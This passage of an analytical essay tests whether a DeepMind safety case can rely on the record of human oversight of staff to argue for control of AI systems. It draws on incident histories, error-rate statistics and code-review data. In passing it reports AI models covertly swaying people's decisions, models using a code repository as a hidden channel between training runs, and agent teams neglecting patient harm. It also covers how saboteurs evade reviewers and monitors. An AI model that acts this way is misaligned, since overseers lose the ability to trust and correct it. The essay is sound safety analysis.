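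Nobody at CrowdStrike knew the file was dangerous. To cause the outage deliberately, a saboteur would have had to discover the mismatch in the sensor's inputs and work out that the tests would not reveal it. At Knight, anyone on the team could have skipped a server, but to do it as sabotage, they would have had to know what the reused flag would start on that server.

A company's staff also have far more chances to cause a disaster by accident than one saboteur has to cause it on purpose. Suppose one software change in ten million triggers a hidden, disastrous flaw. A company whose staff make a million changes a year would have such an accident about once a decade. A saboteur making 100 random changes a year would need about 100,000 years to do the same. A company can therefore have accidents fairly regularly and still be hard to sabotage.

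A saboteur could read the code, study reports of earlier failures and try things out on a test system, rather than choose changes at random. He could also plant a flaw himself, split across two changes months apart that each look like honest work. The known cases of deliberate harm suggest that staff can learn what they need on the job. Kerviel had worked in the departments that checked traders, and Lubitz, like any airline pilot, knew how the cockpit door locked.

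If someone causes severe harm by accident, then severe harm doesn't always require great skill at concealment. The accident doesn't show that an average employee could cause such harm at will, because finding a way to do it may be the hard part. That takes knowledge of the system, which is a different ability from stealth. A model that did badly on DeepMind's tests of hiding its traces and evading monitors might still be good at finding flaws in software.

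### The reply that proper oversight was missing

Knight had no written procedure for a second technician to check the installation, and CrowdStrike did not release its data files in stages. Someone who assumes that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm can argue that neither firm had proper oversight, so neither case counts against the assumption. This reply is only sometimes fair, and a famous example from mathematics helps show when it is empty.

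*Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) presents an imaginary classroom discussion of a rule about solids with flat faces. The number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is supposed to equal 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many corners, edges and faces, so the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

One response is to say that the hollow cube is not a real polyhedron, a move Lakatos called monster-barring. Downing (2019) explains in *The method of monster-barring* that the mathematician redefines a term so that it no longer covers the awkward case. This makes the definition more precise, but if the move can be repeated without limit, it protects the rule from any counterexample.

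The better response is to go back to the proof and find the step that fails for the hollow cube. The proof assumes that once one face is removed, the rest of the surface can be stretched flat, which is impossible here. Mathematicians can then add that assumption to the rule as an explicit condition. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) calls the failing step the "guilty lemma", which may have gone unnoticed until the counterexample.

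For Knight, the equivalent is to write the missing control into the premise, which becomes "staff cannot cause severe harm *where a second person checks every installation*." A future incident could refute this amended premise, and a safety case that uses it must show that the company has the control and that staff carry it out.

The reply is empty if "proper oversight" means whatever would have stopped the accident, because its premise is then true by definition and gives no information about any actual company. Herley makes a similar point about passwords. A secure password can be defined as one with more than six characters, but the definition alone doesn't show that people who follow it suffer fewer break-ins.

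A practical test is whether a competent inspector could have failed the company the day before the accident. An inspector probably could have failed Knight, because the firm was breaking a rule already in force. The CrowdStrike case is much less clear, because an inspector would have found several layers of testing and a belief, common in the industry, that data files were safer than code. Google's cloud outage eleven months later suggests that this belief persisted even after CrowdStrike's outage.

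Defenders who exclude Knight because its controls were too poor to count as ordinary oversight may overlook that they must also exclude every trading firm with equally poor controls and no disaster. Otherwise they are counting weak oversight only when luck prevented a disaster. If they exclude cases consistently, the history of successful oversight may be a good deal shorter than it first appeared.

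### How much a clean record shows

Herley mentions that he had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident. Few security experts would take this as evidence that the password was strong, since it is quite possible that nobody ever tried to guess it. The same doubt applies to a company that has never suffered severe sabotage. Its record depends on how often staff try and on how often an attempt succeeds:

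$$\text{rate of severe sabotage} = \text{rate of attempts} \times \text{chance that an attempt succeeds}$$

DeepMind's argument needs the chance of success to be low. A clean record is direct evidence only about the product of the two.

The rule of three is a simple statistical method for working out how much a record with no bad events can show. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its chance per trial is no more than about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because none of their patients has died. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

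The 3 comes from asking how high the chance *p* could be before a clean record became surprising. The probability of *n* trials in a row without the event is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If *p* were any higher, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time.

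Suppose a hypothetical company has 185,000 employees, the size of Google's workforce, and has gone ten years without severe sabotage. That is 1.85 million employee-years, so the upper bound on the rate of severe sabotage is 3 / 1,850,000, or about 1.6 in a million per employee-year. What this seemingly reassuring figure implies about oversight depends on how many employees attempted it.

| Assumed rate of attempts | Expected attempts in ten years | Upper bound on success per attempt |
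|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 employee-years | 185 | 1.6% |
| 1 per 100,000 employee-years | 18.5 | 16% |
| 1 per million employee-years | 1.85 | None; the formula gives more than 100% |

If there were about 185 attempts, the clean record is good evidence that oversight works. If there were about 18, the record could be clean even if one attempt in six might succeed. If fewer than two were expected in the whole decade, the record is not evidence of how well oversight works. There would be about a 16% chance that nobody made an attempt, which would leave the record clean even if every attempt were certain to succeed.

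The true rate of attempts is unknown, but pilots offer a rough comparison. A pilot alone in a locked cockpit faces almost no barrier, and in four of Jenkins and Butterworth's six cases the pilot is known or suspected to have waited to be alone. The rate of deliberate crashes is therefore probably not far below the rate of serious attempts. If we assume two pilots per flight and 300 flights per pilot each year, a billion flights come to about 6.7 million pilot-years. Six crashes in a billion flights is then roughly one per million pilot-years.

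At that rate of attempts, we could learn nothing about the imaginary company's oversight from a decade without incidents. The comparison is crude, since airlines screen their pilots and a pilot who crashes a plane usually dies. Sabotaging software is much less dangerous for the saboteur, so attempts might be more common, but they would have to be about ten times as common to give even the 16% bound.

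The rate of attempts can also change while oversight stays much the same. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* reports that in American private flying, the risk that a fatal accident was a pilot's suicide was 3.68 times its earlier level in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By the third year, the risk was close to normal again. The first-year figure is imprecise because it comes from only four suicides. Even so, a change in what some pilots wanted to do is a likelier explanation than supervision of private pilots becoming much worse that year and then recovering.

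*Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a systematic review, cites a survey in which 4.1% of airline pilots reported thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead within the previous two weeks. Deliberate crashes are far rarer. Most of the difference must come from the pilots themselves, because a colleague is not always in the next seat.

The rule of three treats employees as separate trials, but they work under many of the same controls, so one hidden weakness could be open to thousands of them. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the bound is also deliberately pessimistic, and the pessimism compounds when one combines several such figures, so the bound shouldn't be read as a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* contains a similar warning and recommends using everything one knows about the risk. In the middle row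 of the table, the real chance of success could easily be 1%. The clean record can't settle that, because it would occur about 83% of the time if the chance were 1% and about 40% of the time if it were 5%. A defender who believes the lower figure needs a further reason based on the controls, such as how they work or how they performed in tests.

### The best defence of a weaker premise

A defender of ordinary oversight can stop claiming that staff cannot cause severe harm and argue that they rarely do, which is almost certainly true. Staff at large companies, airlines and hospitals make enormous numbers of decisions every day, many of them while tired or careless, and nearly every day passes without a catastrophe. If each of 185,000 employees makes ten work decisions a day, 250 days a year, they make about 4.6 billion in a decade. If none of those decisions caused severe harm, the rule of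 three would put the risk below one in a billion per decision.

That figure overstates how well oversight works, because most decisions at work couldn't cause a disaster however they were overseen. If only one in 10,000 could, the relevant number falls to about 460,000 decisions, and the bound rises to about one in 150,000. That is still a respectable record for ordinary management, and critics who list only disasters have not addressed it.

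Research on unusually safe organisations also supports the defender, up to a point. In the 1980s, researchers studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. These organisations did dangerous work at high speed and "in the best cases were nearly error free", according to *Organizing for Reliability*. If people can land jets on a moving ship all day with few disasters, human fallibility doesn't make severe harm inevitable.

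Dulac and colleagues doubt that this generalises. They point out that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities. Air traffic control is safer, but they attribute that to its design. Controllers work in separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. Knight's router and CrowdStrike's update system left staff very little time to do so. The good record of air traffic control is therefore a reason to trust organisations that have similar time to correct mistakes, but a much weaker reason to trust a software company that can change millions of computers at once.

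So the weaker premise is well supported for mostly honest people in systems that give them time to recover. But it doesn't establish the chance that a deliberate attempt succeeds, which DeepMind's safety case depends on.

A company can measure that chance more directly by asking trusted employees to try to get harmless changes that look harmful past their colleagues. If 50 independent attempts all failed, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 6%, a tighter bound than the 16% from 1.85 million employee-years in the middle row of the table. The testers would need the access and inside knowledge of real staff, because a test by outsiders would mostly measure the company's defenses against outsiders.

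## How often people err and how often a second person notices

Ordinary oversight is largely one person checking another's work. At Knight Capital, nobody checked the work of the technician who missed a server. How much a second person helps depends on how often people make mistakes and how often a colleague notices them. Nuclear engineers have spent decades estimating both rates, and hospital researchers have measured them by observing nurses at work.

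### Breaking a job into steps

Human reliability analysis is a way of estimating how much people add to the risk that a system fails. According to *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American weapons laboratory Sandia carried out the first such analysis in the 1950s, on aircraft weapons systems. An analyst lists the errors people could make, works out how they would combine with equipment failures, and estimates how likely each error is.

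Suppose a technician has to install an update on eight servers. The analyst treats each server as a step and gives it a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person gets it wrong on one attempt. If the chance of missing any one server is 0.003, and the eight steps are independent, the chance of missing at least one is

$$1-(1-0.003)^8\approx 0.024$$

or about one installation in 42.

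The analyst then adjusts the probabilities for performance shaping factors, which include personal ones, such as skill or stress, and situational ones, such as noise, time pressure or a badly arranged control panel. Under SPAR-H, a method the NRC published in 2005, the starting error probability for a simple action is 0.001. If the analyst judges that stress makes an error five times as likely, the probability rises to 0.005. Under NRC guidance for SPAR-H, analysts should decide whether a task is a diagnosis or an action, rate the factors, recalculate the probability and only then adjust for the influence of earlier failures.

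The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann developed at Sandia for nuclear power plants and published in final form in 1983. The 1980 draft of their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* gives 0.003 as an example of the chance that an operator misreads an instrument on a routine check. Swain and Guttmann based their probabilities on plant records, simulators, experiments and expert opinion. They thought the probabilities were good enough to compare one way of running a plant with another, which is a more modest use than predicting an accident rate.

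A current successor is IDHEAS-ECA, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) describe in a report for the NRC. An analyst using it considers whether people might fail to notice something, misunderstand the situation, decide badly, carry out an action wrongly or fail to coordinate with another team. To get better data for the method, the NRC asked for a review of existing simulator studies. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024) published that review as *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*.

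### Error rates in simulated control rooms

The best of these data come from South Korea, where researchers reviewed training records of licensed nuclear operators. The records from fully digital control rooms cover 165 exercises between 2017 and 2019, in which crews dealt with simulated emergencies such as a burst pipe or a loss of power. The researchers counted both the errors and the opportunities to make them. Collections of disasters lack the second count, which is needed to calculate an error rate.

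| Task | Errors | Opportunities | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a reading with a limit | 1 | 6,930 | 0.01% |
| Check the state of an indicator | 19 | 9,572 | 0.2% |
| Operate a simple control, such as closing a valve | 37 | 2,762 | 1.3% |
| Keep adjusting a control as the plant responds | 29 | 556 | 5.2% |
| Tell a colleague to operate equipment (older control rooms) | 53 | 830 | 6.4% |

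The highest error rate in this table is more than 400 times the lowest, so how often people err depends heavily on the task. Trained operators almost never misjudged whether a number was above a limit, but they erred much more often when managing a changing process or giving instructions.

The records contain very little about diagnosis. In the digital control rooms, researchers could count only 12 diagnoses. All were correct, but by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as about 25%. CrowdStrike's outage came from a false belief about what the company's software expected, and such errors are much harder to count than wrongly set valves.

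Park and colleagues also report how often the person who made an error, or someone else in the crew, corrected it. Crews corrected 65 of 251 errors (26%) in the digital control rooms and 40 of 128 (31%) in older ones. They corrected errors in gathering information fairly often (15 of 27 in the digital rooms), but corrected only 10 of 77 errors in carrying out an action.

These are low figures for licensed crews working together under a supervisor. Some of the uncorrected errors may not have mattered much, and some exercises may have ended before anyone had reason to check earlier actions. Crews also knew they were in a simulator. Still, if three-quarters of errors go uncorrected when several trained people are watching the same plant, one shouldn't assume that a colleague will normally catch a mistake.

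To find out how much colleagues contributed to correcting errors, Park and colleagues compared the crews with people working alone. In a separate experiment, 36 licensed operators and 36 nuclear engineering students each ran two simplified simulators. On the more complicated one, the operators corrected 3 of their 27 errors, and the students corrected none of their 82. The crews corrected 26% of their errors and the lone operators 11%, which suggests that colleagues help, but the comparison is rough because the simulators were different and the lone operators made few errors. For errors in carrying out an action, the rates were nearly the same, at 13% for the crews and one in nine for the lone operators.

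### When the checker makes the same mistake

Suppose one person makes an error with probability 0.003, and a second person checking the work fails with probability 0.1. Multiplying the two gives the correct rate of undetected errors, three in 10,000 attempts, only if the checker is no more likely to fail when the first person has failed.

A checker is often more likely to fail when the first person has failed, because both learned the job from the same outdated drawing or because a junior assumes that a senior colleague knows best. Dependence is the degree to which one person's failure makes the next person's failure more likely. Swain and Guttmann wrote that complete independence between a worker and a checker is "most unusual". They expected dependence to be greater when two people have similar training and status, and when they work close together in time and place. An analyst unsure between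 two levels of dependence should choose the higher one.

The same problem arises when people check themselves. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a man who adds up a column of figures on his tax return and then checks the total. If he adds from top to bottom both times, he may well repeat his mistake. Adding from bottom to top the second time makes the check more independent and takes no more skill or effort.

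THERP has five levels of dependence: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. If a checker working independently would miss an error with probability *N*, the probabilities at the three middle levels are

$$\text{low: }\frac{1+19N}{20}\qquad\text{moderate: }\frac{1+6N}{7}\qquad\text{high: }\frac{1+N}{2}$$

At zero dependence the probability is *N*, and at complete dependence it is 1. The levels in between can be understood as mixtures of these two extremes. At high dependence, it is as if the checker repeated the first person's mistake half the time and checked independently the other half. At moderate dependence the checker repeats the mistake one time in seven, and at low dependence one time in 20.

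Suppose a company's staff make 10,000 changes a year to a working system, with an error rate of 0.003, so that 30 changes are faulty. A colleague checks every change and, working independently, would miss one error in ten. (That *N* of 0.1 is an assumption for the sake of the example.)

| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses an error | Errors that get through each year |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 3 |
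| Low | 14.5% | 4.4 |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 6.9 |
| High | 55% | 16.5 |
| Complete | 100% | 30 |

Most of these errors would do no serious harm. But the same competent person doing the same check misses more than five times as many errors at high dependence as at zero dependence.

A more accurate checker doesn't solve this problem. Suppose training cuts the checker's own miss rate from 10% to 1%. If the check is independent, the number of errors that get through falls from 3 a year to 0.3. At high dependence, it falls only from 16.5 to about 15, because the checker still repeats the first person's mistake half the time. The company would do better to hide the first person's answer from the checker, or to choose a checker who learned the job elsewhere.

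Adding more checkers also helps less than one might hope. Three reviewers at Optus all missed the same omitted step. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of missing it, the chance that all three would do so was one in 1,000. At high dependence, each reviewer's chance of missing it was 0.55, and the chance that all three would do so was about one in six. The true chance may be higher still, because in THERP each person's failure depends only on the person immediately before. Swain and Guttmann admitted that this is not entirely valid, but thought their data too crude to justify a more elaborate model.

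The weights in the formulas have less support than their precision suggests. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for setting low dependence at 5%, moderate at about 14% and high at 50%. In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann recommended revising the values as data became available, but analysts have gone on using the original values for more than 40 years.

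Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from experiments in which students started up a simulated reactor. For each pair of actions, they measured how often students who failed the earlier one also failed the later one. Their eight worked examples range from about 20% dependence to 100%, so even the lowest is above THERP's moderate level. But each example rests on only one or two students who failed both actions, and including pairs where no student failed both would have lowered the range. The experiment also concerned one person's successive actions, and a second person might be more or less independent than that.

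Other methods do not settle the question either. Park and colleagues describe one that halves the error probability when an extra crew member reviews the work, which is close to THERP's result for a good checker with high dependence. They thought such multipliers might need adjusting. In a newer NRC model, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the situation for whoever acts next, for example by leaving them with less time or a false picture of the plant. This is more sensible than picking one of five labels for dependence, but the analyst needs to know much more.

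### Predictions against real crews

Researchers long tested human reliability analysis (HRA) methods mostly by comparing them with each other, which can show that two analysts disagree but not which of them is right. The International HRA Empirical Study instead compared the methods' predictions with the performance of real crews (*Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*).

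The crews worked in a control room simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Teams of analysts used different methods to predict how the crews would do in simulated accidents. A group of experts then compared each team's predictions with the results (NRC). After a pilot phase, the study covered nine actions crews had to take when a steam generator tube burst, and four after the loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor (NRC). Analysts had to predict both how likely crews were to fail and what would make an action difficult, so a team could not do well just by guessing a number.

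A later American study looked more closely at the analysts. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) covers both studies and compares teams that used the same method. When two such teams give different probabilities for the same action, the difference comes from the analysts' judgement, for example about how stressful a situation is. The NRC made reducing this "analyst-to-analyst variability" a goal of IDHEAS.

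Simulator studies are best at testing predictions about difficult actions. If 15 crews attempt something and all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 20%, by the rule of three. Confirming a rate as low as 0.3% would take about 1,000 attempts without a failure, and no one can put that many crews through a simulated accident. The low probabilities that analysts give to routine work are therefore the hardest to verify.

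Examination records help a little because there are so many of them. American operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or about 1.1%, in the tests they take to keep their licences. When the NRC had licence examiners estimate the failure rates using a simplified version of THERP, their estimates were wrong by a factor of two on average. That is fairly accurate for predicting human behaviour, but an average can hide large errors on individual tasks, and the examiners filled gaps in the records with their own experience. In the example of 10,000 changes, doubling or halving the error rate matters less than whether the checker is independent.

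### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals are a good place to study second checks because many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. In the strictest version, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. But the first nurse often says something like "this is 5 millilitres, all right?" Researchers call that a primed check, because the second nurse knows what answer to expect.

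In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know how each dose had been checked then compared the doses with the patients' records to find errors.

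Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made an independent check for only 36 of them (1%). The check was primed for 3,296 doses (92.5%) and incomplete or missing for the other 231. An audit that looked only for two signatures would have counted the primed checks as compliant.

The required double-checks made no clear difference to how often errors occurred or how serious they could have been. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

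Westbrook and colleagues had data on only 36 independent checks, too few to tell whether they worked. The primed checks they tested did poorly even by THERP's standards. In the example above, a checker at high dependence catches 45% of errors, which is better than the most favourable end of the range for these nurses. The comparison is loose, because some errors may happen after the check and the doses that nurses didn't double-check may have been simpler. But it suggests that high dependence is not too pessimistic an assumption for two busy people standing at the same trolley.

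The optional checks had better results. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check has a specific doubt, and a colleague who hears it looks harder. Or perhaps more careful nurses ask for more checks and would have made fewer errors anyway. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations.

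Earlier research gives double-checking little more support. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched five databases for studies of the practice in hospitals. Only one high-quality study found fewer errors with a double-check, and none found less harm to patients, according to the summary by PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* that the review mainly showed a lack of good studies. That is a fair defence of independent checks, but they are little help in a hospital where nurses almost never perform them.

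*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that the common obstacles to double-checking were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and having no second nurse nearby. Nurses also skipped checks when the risk seemed low. In earlier observational studies, nurses carried out between about half and almost all of the required checks. Zhao and colleagues add that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior, and that two checkers may each rely on the other. A second checker can therefore make the first person less careful. THERP's formulas don't account for this, since they leave the first person's error rate unchanged.

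Staff may skip most of a double-check even in a safety exercise. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff had to find planted errors and avoid hazards while giving a strong painkiller. They typically dealt with six of the eight problems but did only one of the double-check's seven items. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the item checked most often.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, is only weak evidence that second checks reduce errors. Units in which a second nurse checked the preparation of only the most dangerous drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked every drug. But units with no second check were not clearly worse than those that checked every drug. If less checking caused more errors, the units with no checks should have done worst. It seems more likely that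 the units checking only the most dangerous drugs introduced those checks in response to frequent errors, or were more willing to report errors.

It is hard to say how far the nursing results apply to software. A programmer can usually review a colleague's change alone and without a patient waiting, which should make the review more independent. But the reviewer normally starts with the author's description of what the change does, which is a form of priming.

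All these figures concern honest errors. A saboteur can choose a friendly or overworked reviewer and write the description so that it draws attention away from the fault. Reviewers therefore probably catch a larger share of honest errors than of deliberate ones, unless the saboteur is clumsy.

### Automation and alarms

Companies often add automatic tools to make up for the limits of human checking, and these tools change how people pay attention. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automatic system too readily, either by accepting its output despite contrary evidence or by not looking for problems it hasn't flagged.

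Park and colleagues measured something close to the second kind. They compared how often students made errors when starting up a simulated reactor by hand and with automatic controls. The students were about four times as likely to make an error on the automated tasks, even though these involved fewer steps and left them free to do other things. While the automatic system raised the reactor's power, many of them stopped watching the core temperature, which they were supposed to keep below a limit.

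The effect among the students was only marginally significant, and the overall correlation between automation and error was very weak. Licensed operators also made more errors with automation, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Experience may protect people from this kind of inattention, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it in experts.

Alarms create a different problem, called alert fatigue, in which people who receive many false alarms begin to dismiss them all. Even a fairly accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose an automatic monitor screens the 10,000 changes in the earlier example, of which 30 are faulty, and flags 90% of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones. Over the year it raises 27 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so roughly 19 alarms in 20 are false.

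Someone who dismissed all of those alarms without looking would be right 95% of the time. If the monitor were meant to detect sabotage, and only one of the 10,000 changes was malicious, they would be right more than 99% of the time. Each dismissal would seem reasonable, and the person would get no feedback until they dismissed a real alarm. Nokia's staff in the Optus outage and the staff who checked Kerviel's trades explained away real alerts in much the same way.

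Reducing false alarms can help a great deal. If the monitor flagged only 0.5% of sound changes, about one alarm in three would point to a faulty change, and the person answering the alarms would have good reason to look at each one. But the usual way to reduce false alarms is to make the monitor less sensitive, which also makes it miss more faulty changes.

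## Whether the record of human staff carries over to AI systems

Even if ordinary oversight had always stopped staff from causing severe harm, DeepMind would still have to show that this record applies to AI. That would require people to oversee AI systems at least as closely as they have overseen staff, and AI systems to resemble staff in the ways that make oversight work. There is now direct evidence against the first claim, mostly from software companies. The second is harder to judge, because some differences between AI systems and staff make AI easier to oversee.

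### How closely people check AI-written work

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 code changes by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

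The number of changes tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by only 50%, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI tools.

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer went on writing comments on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

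A defender of oversight can point out that code quality seemed to hold up. The share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. He et al. also looked for a burst of bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes and found none. If lighter review had let in a lot of bad code, at least one of these measures would probably have risen, so a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely.

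However, a change is reverted only when someone notices a problem and decides to undo it, so the revert rate misses faults that nobody has found yet. The counter that Knight's programmers moved in 2005 did no damage until 2012, and CrowdStrike's mismatched inputs went unnoticed for five months. Neither would have appeared in a count of early reverts. The rate can also fall because people are looking less carefully. He and colleagues add that a growing volume of changes dilutes the rate, which also misses outages and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

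The sample is also too small to show much about rare disasters. Even if all 196,212 changes had gone live without causing one, the rule of three would only show that the risk was below about one in 65,000 per change. The imaginary company with a million consequential acts a year needed the risk to be about one in 500 million per act.

At this company, among changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. So people there may well have overseen AI as closely as they oversaw staff, but partly because they now reviewed everyone's work less. DeepMind's argument relies on the past success of oversight, which came from the amount of review people did then, so equal treatment alone is not enough to support it.

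Reviewers at other organisations comment on code less than they used to, and they review changes made with AI less often than other changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,100 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level on changes that used AI and to 46% on the rest. The true gap between the two groups could be larger or smaller, since some of the apparently human changes must include AI work that left no trace.

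AI can help reviewers, but it doesn't seem to have removed the burden of reviewing so much AI-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. The results did not support the idea that using AI for review eliminates the difficulty, and interviews suggested that people turned to AI reviewers because they were already struggling with the volume.

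Barrett and colleagues expected oversight to weaken roughly as follows. A team first gives an AI system low-risk work, such as writing tests. The work is good, so the team gives the system more freedom and checks it less, until nobody fully understands the code. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because at each step the good record so far looks like a reason to check less.

### When AI agents check one another

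If AI tools now do much of the reviewing, it matters how well they do it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. All the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so no program could meet both requirements and the agents had to choose which one to break.

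A single agent tended to put patients first, while a team of one manager and eight programmers caught far fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for the next two, and five points or less for the two least capable. But in a second task, where getting clicks conflicted with limiting misinformation in a news feed, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. How a model behaves alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a different team. DeepMind's stealth and awareness tests examined a model working alone.

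Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the single agent's advantage. The evidence was much weaker in the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

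Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Teams did best when they had written safety requirements for the whole system and one agent with the authority to enforce them. With both in place, most teams behaved almost like a single agent.

This was an artificial test with goals that nobody could meet all at once, so it doesn't show how often AI reviewers miss an ordinary bug. But it is a reason to doubt that a company keeps the same protection when it replaces a human reviewer with an AI one. The agents' failure also resembles that of the three reviewers before the Optus outage, and AI systems can share the weaknesses that make human staff unreliable.

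### Where AI systems differ from employees

The simplest difference between AI agents and human staff is speed. Kerviel took more than two weeks to build his last position at Société Générale, so a good daily check could have caught him partway through. An AI agent can take thousands of actions between daily checks. A company can slow an agent down or make it wait for approval, but the company then loses some of the time it hoped to save.

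The number of copies matters because copies share their flaws. Suppose that 1,000 employees each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of misreading an ambiguous instruction. On average, one person misreads it, and 999 colleagues are in a position to notice. Now suppose that 1,000 copies of a model have the same chance of misreading it, but all respond in the same way. The average number of errors is the same, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that every copy gets it wrong, which would leave no copy able to catch the mistake.

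Real copies fall somewhere in between. They receive different inputs, and their outputs are somewhat random. When Srinivasan and colleagues ran the same setup about 30 times, some runs went much worse than others. Staff share flaws too, especially if they learned from the same manual. Still, a second copy of the model that wrote a change is likely to be a highly dependent checker, in the sense Swain and Guttmann used for people.

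Copies of an AI system may also have more access together than anyone intended. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that if each copy has only the permissions its job needs, the copies together might have nearly the access of a network administrator. In April 2026 they could not say whether copies could communicate with each other. Five months later, OpenAI disclosed that models in training had used an internal software repository as a message board between separate runs, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).

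A model may also be better than its reviewer at the skill under review, such as finding weaknesses in software. Managers have always supervised specialists who know more than they do, but they could ask a second specialist. If the only comparable specialist is another copy of the model, a second opinion is worth much less. The reviewer may then have to rely on whether the change passed its tests and on the model's own explanation, which can mislead. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that in DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time.

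Other differences make AI agents easier to oversee than human staff. An employer can log every command an agent runs and much of the text it produces while working, whereas it can't record everything an employee reads, types and considers. It can also pause an agent mid-task or withdraw its access without holding a disciplinary hearing or creating a resentful employee. If one copy of an agent turns out to have a flaw, the developer can check every copy for it and correct them together.

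The biggest advantage developers have over researchers who study control-room crews may be that they can run a model through the same situation 1,000 times, change one detail and do it again. This works best inside a closed system. If the agent was using a live website, the developer can't restore the website to its earlier state, and the simulated version may differ in the detail that mattered.

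If a developer fully logs an AI system's activity, slows the system down and tests it heavily, oversight could be stronger than any an employer has applied to staff. But this would be a new kind of oversight, so evidence that it works would have to come from how those controls perform, and the record of human employees would add little.

### How an employee's error can make an AI system dangerous

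DeepMind's comparison treats the AI system as a potentially disloyal employee and the people around it as the safeguard. The outside reviewers also considered the opposite arrangement, in which an honest employee makes a mistake and the AI system turns it into a disaster. They worked through three imaginary examples:

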